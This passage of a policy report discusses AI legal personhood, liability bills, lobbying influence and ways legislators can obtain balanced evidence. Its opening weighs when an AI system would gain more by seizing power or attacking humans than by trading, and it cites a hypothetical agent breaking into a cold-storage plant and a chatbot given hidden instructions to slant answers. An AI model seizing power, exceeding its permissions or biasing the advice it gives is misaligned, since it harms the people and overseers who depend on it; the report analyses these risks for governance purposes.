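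Trade could change that calculation. Suppose property and contract rights let the two sides do business worth 2 a year to each while peace lasts. After five years of peace, each side has 13, while a surprise attack still brings only 4. Neither side now wants to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. The AI system must be able to trust the courts, though, because a contract is worthless to it if humans can cancel the deal and keep the system's earnings.

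The argument depends on those numbers. If an AI system could gain 20 by seizing power, gaining 13 from trade would not deter it, and more capable systems will presumably have more to gain from force. Each side would still attack if it expected an attack, since attacking would then yield 1 instead of 0. Property rights would also let a hostile system legally build up money and computing power before attacking. Salib and Goldstein's proposal looks most useful for systems capable enough to trade but not to take over.

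It is also hard to work out which AI system to sue. A lab may run thousands of copies of the agent that broke into the cold-storage plant, and copies can share tasks or change from week to week. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity owned by humans and run by AI systems, partly to solve this problem. The plant's owner would sue the registered entity without having to identify the copy responsible. The A-corp resembles Delaware's AIC and raises the same question about how much money the entity must hold.

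Others reach a similar position from legal theory. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues for giving AI limited legal agency because states, trusts and corporations already have it without being conscious. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) worry that autonomous agents will threaten the law's coherence, because existing legal categories assume that anything that acts is either a person or someone's tool.

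### Lost accountability and multiplied votes

Quite different groups now oppose AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, opposes it because personhood could weaken human control and accountability. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* in April 2026. Ehrett (2026) argues that American law reserved natural rights for humans because of beliefs about how humans were created, and warns that lawyers could extend the rights of corporations to AI systems by analogy.

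Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, argues that firms could use AI personhood to avoid accountability. A firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take openly, and let it fail when something went wrong. He thinks existing law is better because it treats AI as a tool and makes companies responsible, though victims usually still have to prove fault.

His other main argument is that AI systems can be copied. If they could vote, a company could outnumber the residents of an average US congressional district (about 760,000) by running a million copies of one model, each with much the same interests. A commentary in AI Frontiers raises the same concern, although it favours keeping personhood possible.

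Almost nobody who proposes limited personhood wants AI systems to vote, so this objection applies mainly to full citizenship. Brakel accepts this distinction, saying that the "thin" personhood of companies stops well short of free speech. In the United States, however, corporations have free-speech rights, including the right to spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. An AI-run company might claim the same right. A lab can already spend its own money this way, so a thousand AI-run companies would not give it more to spend. But they could make it much harder for voters to see where the money came from.

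Hoel and Aguirre (Aguirre also works at the Future of Life Institute) go further than Brakel. They reject even company-style rights, which they expect to cause humans to lose power step by step. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of AI systems, and records of their decisions that a court can read. These measures would have helped the plant's owner, who needs to know what the agent did and who was supposed to be supervising it.

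Most voters agree with the opponents of AI personhood. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Few politicians would lose votes by supporting an exclusion bill, which helps explain why such bills can pass easily without a lobbying campaign.

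### Leaving the question open

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes why delay is attractive. Some future AI system may have "debatable" personhood, meaning that for all anyone knows it might deserve the same moral consideration as a human or almost none. Granting or refusing such systems full rights could then be catastrophic. Humans might sacrifice real interests for nothing if they grant rights to systems that have no experiences, or mistreat systems on an enormous scale if they refuse rights to ones that do.

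Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to develop inner experience. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of it within ten years. He also writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He objects to laws that decide the matter with no provision for new evidence.

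He suggests changing exclusion laws so that they either expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or require legislators to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed materially. Britain did something similar for animals by creating a committee to advise Parliament as evidence about their sentience develops.

Rost overstates the problem when he writes that these laws close the question "permanently", because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But existing law usually survives, as Baumgartner and colleagues found, and AI systems have no constituency to press for repeal. Rost also fears that declaring the question settled could discourage research. He compares these laws to the Dickey Amendment of 1996. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but federal funding for that research fell by 96% afterward. He admits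 the comparison is imperfect, because the exclusion bills do not touch research budgets.

AI Frontiers suggests narrower prohibitions. A state worried about AI-human marriage could ban only that, and one worried about political power could ban AI voting. Legislators could also test limited legal status on a small scale. Delaware's plan is close to such a test, though its designers are at least as interested in whether the new company works for business as in whether it keeps agents law-abiding.

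Another approach is to avoid building systems whose status would be in doubt. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration includes the principle that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", as quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*. Hoel and Aguirre also want networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Suleyman, by contrast, wants to minimize the outward markers of consciousness. Training a model never to claim that it suffers would reduce public sympathy for it, but would not show whether it suffers. If it did, the training would have removed some of the evidence, which would benefit a lab that preferred to avoid a welfare law.

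Lawmakers can leave the question of AI personhood open without making victims wait for a remedy. The sponsors of the Ohio and Oklahoma bills wanted to stop companies from blaming their software, and California's AB 316 already does this without mentioning consciousness.

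## How lawmakers can hear competing arguments

Several states passed laws denying AI legal personhood with almost no organized opposition and little advice from people who study AI or consciousness. Legislators hear from more people about liability, but the best-prepared usually work for companies or trade groups. Congress and the states could, for example, hire their own engineers or require lobbyists to publish the text they propose. The right response depends partly on whether lawmakers lack evidence or have plenty and read only what suits them.

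### Evidence in public comments on AI rules

Federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive, so researchers can check what each group submitted. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage by sending an agency large amounts of technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI policy. They selected 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies. Each docket dealt mainly with AI and led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, the team kept 2,664 after removing 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as mass-campaign letters and unreadable files.

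The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find each sentence that cited a source. In a test on 101 comments the team had marked by hand, the model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned did cite a source. The final list had 26,540 citations. A little over half were to websites, about a fifth each to research articles and government documents, and 6% to laws or court cases.

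The table shows the estimated number of sources in a comment of average length. It also compares how often each group cited research and legal sources with how often businesses did.

| Who commented | Sources per comment | Research articles (businesses = 1) | Legal sources (businesses = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
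| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | about 8 | 1.2* |

*Not clearly different from businesses.

Businesses sent 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but they cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Tran and colleagues point out that this is awkward for companies that ask for "evidence-based policymaking". The finding also counts against the simplest account of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies.

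A subtler kind of capture is still possible. Comparing comments of equal length ignores how long they are, and a 60-page comment can take up much of a small office's time even if it cites very little. Citation counts also miss a lab's first-hand knowledge. A lab could spend ten pages describing how its agents behave in internal tests without citing anything, and no university could check the account. Companies and their trade associations may also divide the work. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so an agency may get practical claims from a company and the legal argument from its association. The study measures what agencies received, and how much of it they used is still unknown.

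Officials cannot find independent evidence just by discounting what companies send, because other groups also cite their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters with traceable sources cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The paper's figures show that universities cited their own research most often, although its discussion suggests that businesses do. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses stood out for how much of their own cited research, 64%, had not yet gone through peer review.

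### Different research for each party

Good evidence can reach Congress and still influence only one party. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from ideological think tanks. Democrats and Republicans had only 5% to 6% of the papers in common. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the parties cannot share a paper that only one document cites, but the overlap would have been 12% to 13% if party had made no difference. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, the parties shared 31%, about half the 59% expected by chance. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers* reports a similar overall figure, 6.7%, from a follow-up study.

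The gap persists when both sides write about the same policy. Furnas and colleagues compared two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right. Together the two papers cited 62 scientific papers, but only one appeared in both. The left-leaning paper cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects income distribution, while the right-leaning one cited research on employment.

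In debates on AI liability, supporters of strict liability might cite research on what makes companies careful, while opponents might cite research on what delays useful products. Both sets of research could be accurate, but a senator who saw only one would still be poorly informed.

Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely as those under Republican control to cite science in a document. But many of these documents are hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the citations partly reflect which witnesses the majority invited. For AI, this difference also matters less than how much each party trusts scientific institutions. In a survey of about 3,500 staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy". Republicans' lower trust could weaken Tony Rost's proposal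 to have the Academies' findings trigger a review of exclusion laws, since most sponsors of those laws have been Republicans.

Congressional staff also misjudge what voters want. In a survey published in 2019, the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about a hundred senior aides to estimate their constituents' support for policies such as background checks on gun buyers, and many estimates were far off. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more distorted views of public opinion, and aides tended to assume that voters agreed with them. The sample was small, and aides may choose groups whose views they already share, so it is unclear how much the groups caused the errors. Good polling in each district would be a cheap way to correct them, although the Illinois poll on SB 3444 showed how much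 results depend on the wording of the question.

### Experiments on briefing officials

Officials sometimes change policy when someone gives them research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by ten percentage points, from 32%. The invitation itself raised the chance by only about four points, because most of the invited mayors didn't attend.

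A second experiment tested how 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, reacted to studies of early-childhood programmes. On average, they would give up about $36 of an experimental budget to learn a study's result, and they changed their beliefs after seeing it. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the officials accepted only results that fitted their views, although about a quarter did not change their beliefs. So the parties in Congress may cite different research partly because they receive it from different people.

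*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test in Congress. The team randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. In the first group, staff described what they needed to know about child and family policy, and the team introduced them to researchers who could help. The second group received only publicly available research materials. Over the next six months, about 23% more offices in the first group introduced bills containing language about research. The first group also valued research 7% more for understanding issues, but no more as a direct basis for policy.

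These results warrant caution because the team helped to design the programme it was testing and counted a bill as using research even if it only called for more studies. Yew and Judge found AI labs calling for more research before lawmakers pass binding rules, so by this measure a bill that replaced a duty of care with a two-year study could count as a success. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for bills on substance abuse and human trafficking, and in state legislatures. There is also some demand for this kind of help. In an earlier pilot described in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence.

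Sending research by email is cheaper than arranging meetings. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which state legislators who received research fact sheets wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that referred to research. A post is much easier to write than a bill, so this increase doesn't show that fact sheets would affect legislation.

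In an experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer, reported in *Legislating while Learning* (2018), a staff member of a bipartisan caucus briefed 76 members of a state legislature on bills affecting military veterans. Each member heard about four bills chosen at random from 16. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but 76% of the legislators who had heard about the error voted for the bill, compared with 93% of those who had not. The briefing may therefore have left some members doubtful for too long. This evidence comes from one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact, and only about 19 legislators had heard about the error. Still, it suggests that a short briefing can warn members about a bad clause. A committee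 would want such a warning when a company's draft contains imprecise language on preemption.

A briefing can also influence legislators who never attended it. For every ten legislators the briefings persuaded, about eight of their office neighbours followed, according to LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019). The influence of a misleading briefing could presumably spread the same way.

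Who gives the briefing may matter. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave legislators policy information and had no detectable effect. In one experiment, a caucus staffer gave other legislators the same information as the lobbyist, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature. The staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated four percentage points, while the lobbyist's lowered it by about one. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more. That seems plausible, but chance could explain both estimates. The lobbyists also arrived after most of the drafting was done, and a lab may have more influence before a bill's sponsor has chosen the wording.

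None of these experiments presented officials with two competing arguments. Nobody was campaigning against reminder letters in Brazil, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans' groups. The studies are good evidence that many officials will listen to a clear briefing, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a lab then sends its own expert. Zelizer also found that the briefings mainly persuaded members already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor, which made members more divided.

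### A technical office inside Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own experts study new technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. When a committee asked for a study, OTA staff assembled outside advisers with opposing interests, checked the technical claims and set out several policy options without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

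Such an office could help with AI liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, the owner of the cold-storage plant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Members of Congress currently depend on the labs and their critics to tell them whether a permission check would make an agent useless. Engineers employed by Congress could build the check and measure how many ordinary tasks it blocked.

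The Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget was about $22 million, or somewhat less than $50 million in 2026 prices. Meta, Amazon and Google together spent $57 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Salaries might still be a problem, because a lab can pay a good AI engineer several times what Congress normally pays.

OTA's main practical weakness was its slowness. A full study often took more than a year, while the FRONTIER Act went from a public draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. In addition to long reports, a new office would need to publish short answers within days.

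The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was also politically vulnerable. In 1984 it angered supporters of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space by publishing a paper that expressed strong doubts about the plan. Some Republicans came to think the office favoured Democrats, and a new Republican majority later closed it while cutting Congress's own budget. An office that depends on politicians for its money every year has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Congress could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing funding for several years, though a later Congress could still reverse the decision.

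The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of OTA's work. It began assessing technologies in 2002 and in 2019 created a larger science team, which grew to more than 100 people. The team publishes both full reports and two-page summaries. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, so the agency has more protection than OTA had. But the team covers everything from vaccines to nuclear waste, and GAO has no bipartisan board of members of Congress who might defend an unwelcome finding. Adding AI engineers to GAO would probably be quicker than reopening OTA, and harder for one committee chair to undo.

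### Fairer hearings and published drafts

Committee chairs choose most witnesses. House rules also let the minority party call its own, which produces some balance between the parties but not necessarily between those who would gain from a bill and those who would lose. None of the 21 witnesses at the Senate AI hearings that Leach studied spoke for insurers or accident victims. For a liability bill, a committee could invite someone who would have to pay more under it and someone who might collect less.

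Giving each side one witness at a hearing would cost very little. Its main weakness is that it can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. It works best for disputes about who should bear a loss, where both sides have real interests, and worst for technical questions that tests can answer. House witnesses from outside government must already disclose certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Congress could also require them to disclose payments from any company that the bill under discussion would affect.

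Members may also learn more from talking to each other than from making speeches at televised hearings. In another of Zelizer's experiments, group discussion among state legislators appeared to reduce the partisan divide in support for bills.

**Publishing lobbyists' positions and proposed text** would give outsiders something specific to answer. Massachusetts and Colorado already make lobbyists state their clients' positions, which federal reports leave out. Congress could do the same, and could also require companies to file any wording they send to a congressional office within, say, two weeks of sending it. If a lab had proposed the word "development" for the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act, such a filing could have let lawyers for accident victims explain the consequences before a committee voted. Researchers testing for capture would also have direct evidence of what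 the company wanted.

Companies already write these drafts, so filing them would take little work. Enforcement would be harder, because a lobbyist could suggest wording by phone or ask a friendly professor to send it. Some companies might also stop giving lawmakers' offices frank technical advice if it would become public, so the rule should probably let them remove trade secrets. A fair rule would have to cover safety groups, trial lawyers and unions as well as labs.

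Publishing the text helps only if people have time to read it. California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* valued nonpartisan research but had limited capacity to use it. The paper's suggestions include limiting how many bills members introduce, matching the number of bills to the number of staff, and requiring a minimum waiting period so that members can read a bill. A waiting period might have given California's whistleblower advocates a chance to fight the late changes to SB 53. But it would also give well-funded opponents more time to organize and could slow the response to an emergency.

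### Who pays the independent experts

Lawmakers often ask for independent experts without asking who pays them. Critics raised concerns about company funding when Microsoft, OpenAI and other firms helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices. Academic researchers may not be fully independent either, because some depend on labs for computing power or early access to models.

Money from foundations can create similar problems. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The fellows may have held the same views before anyone paid them, and the offices needed the help. But a lawmaker hearing from a fellow about a bill that Anthropic supported would have wanted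 to know about the connection.

AI policy groups' financial dependence on the labs is likely to grow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that money goes to AI policy groups, a large part of the field that is supposed to check the labs will depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling the shares first and giving the money to an endowment they do not control.

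Even research on how lawmakers use evidence raises questions about funders' influence. Furnas and colleagues found that Democrats cite more science than Republicans do, and they acknowledge support from two foundations and two progressive organizations, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress. Their data and code are public, so a Republican who doubts the finding can check it. Being able to check the work is a better protection against bias than trying to find researchers with no funders.

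Lawmakers could also use public money to pay engineers, actuaries and lawyers to represent future victims of AI accidents. California's utilities regulator has a similar program, which requires utilities to compensate groups that represent customers in its hearings if those groups contribute substantially to its decision. A levy of two cents on every $100 of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise about $26 million a year at their autumn 2026 run rates, roughly what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

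The labs would pay the levy but should have no say in who receives the money. An administration friendly to the industry could still choose weak groups to fund. Dividing the choice among several bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, state attorneys general and a panel of universities, would make this harder.

**Fellowships** can start quickly and are cheaper than a permanent office because they cost little more than each fellow's salary. Fellows work in the office writing the bill. But many leave after a year, some for jobs at labs. A public fund could pay for longer placements and require fellows to wait before lobbying for companies affected by bills they worked on.

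In **citizens' assemblies**, randomly chosen members of the public study a question, hear from opposing advocates and make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended changing the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. An assembly might suit AI personhood better than the details of a safe harbour, because personhood involves moral choices on which experts have no special authority.

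Large citizens' assemblies are expensive. A French convention of 150 citizens on climate policy cost more than €5 million, and lawmakers then weakened or ignored many of its proposals. Organizers also influence the result by choosing the speakers and the questions. In 2023, Meta paid for a public deliberation on generative AI that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run. A company can fund a fair discussion, but Meta should not choose the questions for a discussion of its own liability for accidents.

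### Asking a lab's chatbot about AI bills

Many aides can now get help from a chatbot without calling a lobbyist or an expert. In 2024 the House's administrative office blocked staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it feared data leaks, but in September 2025 the House announced that it would begin giving them access. The month before, Anthropic had offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1.

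Chatbots could make lobbying less unequal. A senator who wants strict liability for AI developers may have no wealthy ally to supply research and draft text, but one of her aides could use a good chatbot to draft a bill and list objections to it in an afternoon.

The companies selling these tools have a stake in the answers. Suppose an aide asks a lab's model to compare two safe harbours, one for labs that took reasonable care and one for labs that merely avoided recklessness. If the answer describes the difference as "technical", the aide may not realize that it could cost the plant's owner $170 million. This could happen without the lab intending it, because a model trained on industry statements might repeat the industry's emphasis.

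Companies can also deliberately change their chatbots' answers. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instructions. Those instructions were easy to find, but a bias introduced in training could be much harder to detect.

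Asking several chatbots is only a partial solution. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini come from rival companies, but all three could save money if Congress limited developers' liability, so agreement among their models would be weak evidence that the limit was fair. An open-weight model running on Congress's own computers would keep an aide's questions away from the labs, but its developer might still benefit from exemptions for open models.

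Chatbots are safer to use for work that staff can check. Tran and colleagues used models from two labs to study comments on AI rules, although companies like Google submit such comments. They tested the output against examples they had marked by hand. In one check of Claude Opus 5's high-confidence source classifications, 620 of 623 were correct. A committee could have a model list every clause that changes who pays, then have a lawyer compare the list with the bill. Staff could also ask the same question twice with the companies' names swapped to see whether the advice changed.

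### A one-page brief on an exclusion bill

A short brief that presents the best arguments from each side could help members who would otherwise see only one side's research. The example below is for a committee considering an exclusion bill like Ohio's HB 469.

> The bill declares that AI systems are not conscious, bars them from legal personhood and forbids them to own property or manage companies. It makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm, and its developer responsible only for negligence or a defect. AI systems have no legal personhood now, so banning it would have little immediate effect, but the liability clause could affect the next accident. Supporters argue that people and companies should answer for the machines they make and use. If an AI system could be a legal person, a firm might give it $5 million, let it take large risks and leave victims with the losses. A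 firm could also run a million copies and claim rights for each. Many supporters believe that rights belong to humans by nature, however capable machines become. They also argue that elected legislators should decide this, and can repeal the law if they change their minds. Opponents point out that California has already stopped companies from blaming their software, without ruling on consciousness. They argue that legislators cannot settle a scientific question by voting on it, and that if legislators are wrong, AI systems will have no votes or money with which to seek repeal. Limited legal status, with compulsory insurance, might also give some victims a defendant that can pay. Under the bill, developers keep full control of their models and may owe less if courts put most of the responsibility on users, while businesses that use AI may owe more. Accident victims gain if both developers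 and users remain liable, and lose if only an underinsured user is liable. Companies that want AI systems as managers lose. In one survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience by 2034. No court has decided whether this bill's definition of "owner" includes a developer, and insurers have little data on what AI agents' accidents will cost. Legislators could vote on consciousness, personhood and liability separately, state that developers and users both remain liable for negligence, or make the law expire after ten years unless they renew it. Two supporters and two opponents checked the case for their own side, and their employers, funders and positions on the bill are on the back.

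The last entry is the main protection against a biased brief. Before the committee receives the brief, staff should ask people on each side whether they would sign the case it makes for their side. For this bill, supporters might include the sponsor and someone worried about companies escaping liability, and opponents might include a philosopher of mind and a lawyer who represents accident victims. Staff should also ask the major labs to state a position, and should record any refusal.

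The brief would take a few days of staff time, far less than a full technical study. But the writer still chooses which arguments are "best" and has to fit them on one page. Two columns can also hide disagreements within a side. For example, a religious conservative and a lawyer for accident victims might both support the bill but want very different liability clauses. Separate votes would let them express that disagreement.

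A legislature could test the format the way Zelizer tested his briefings. For each of several AI bills, it could give the brief to a random half of the members. It could later ask all members to explain the other side's strongest argument and say who would pay after an accident. The members who had the brief should do better on both, even if they vote the same way as before.
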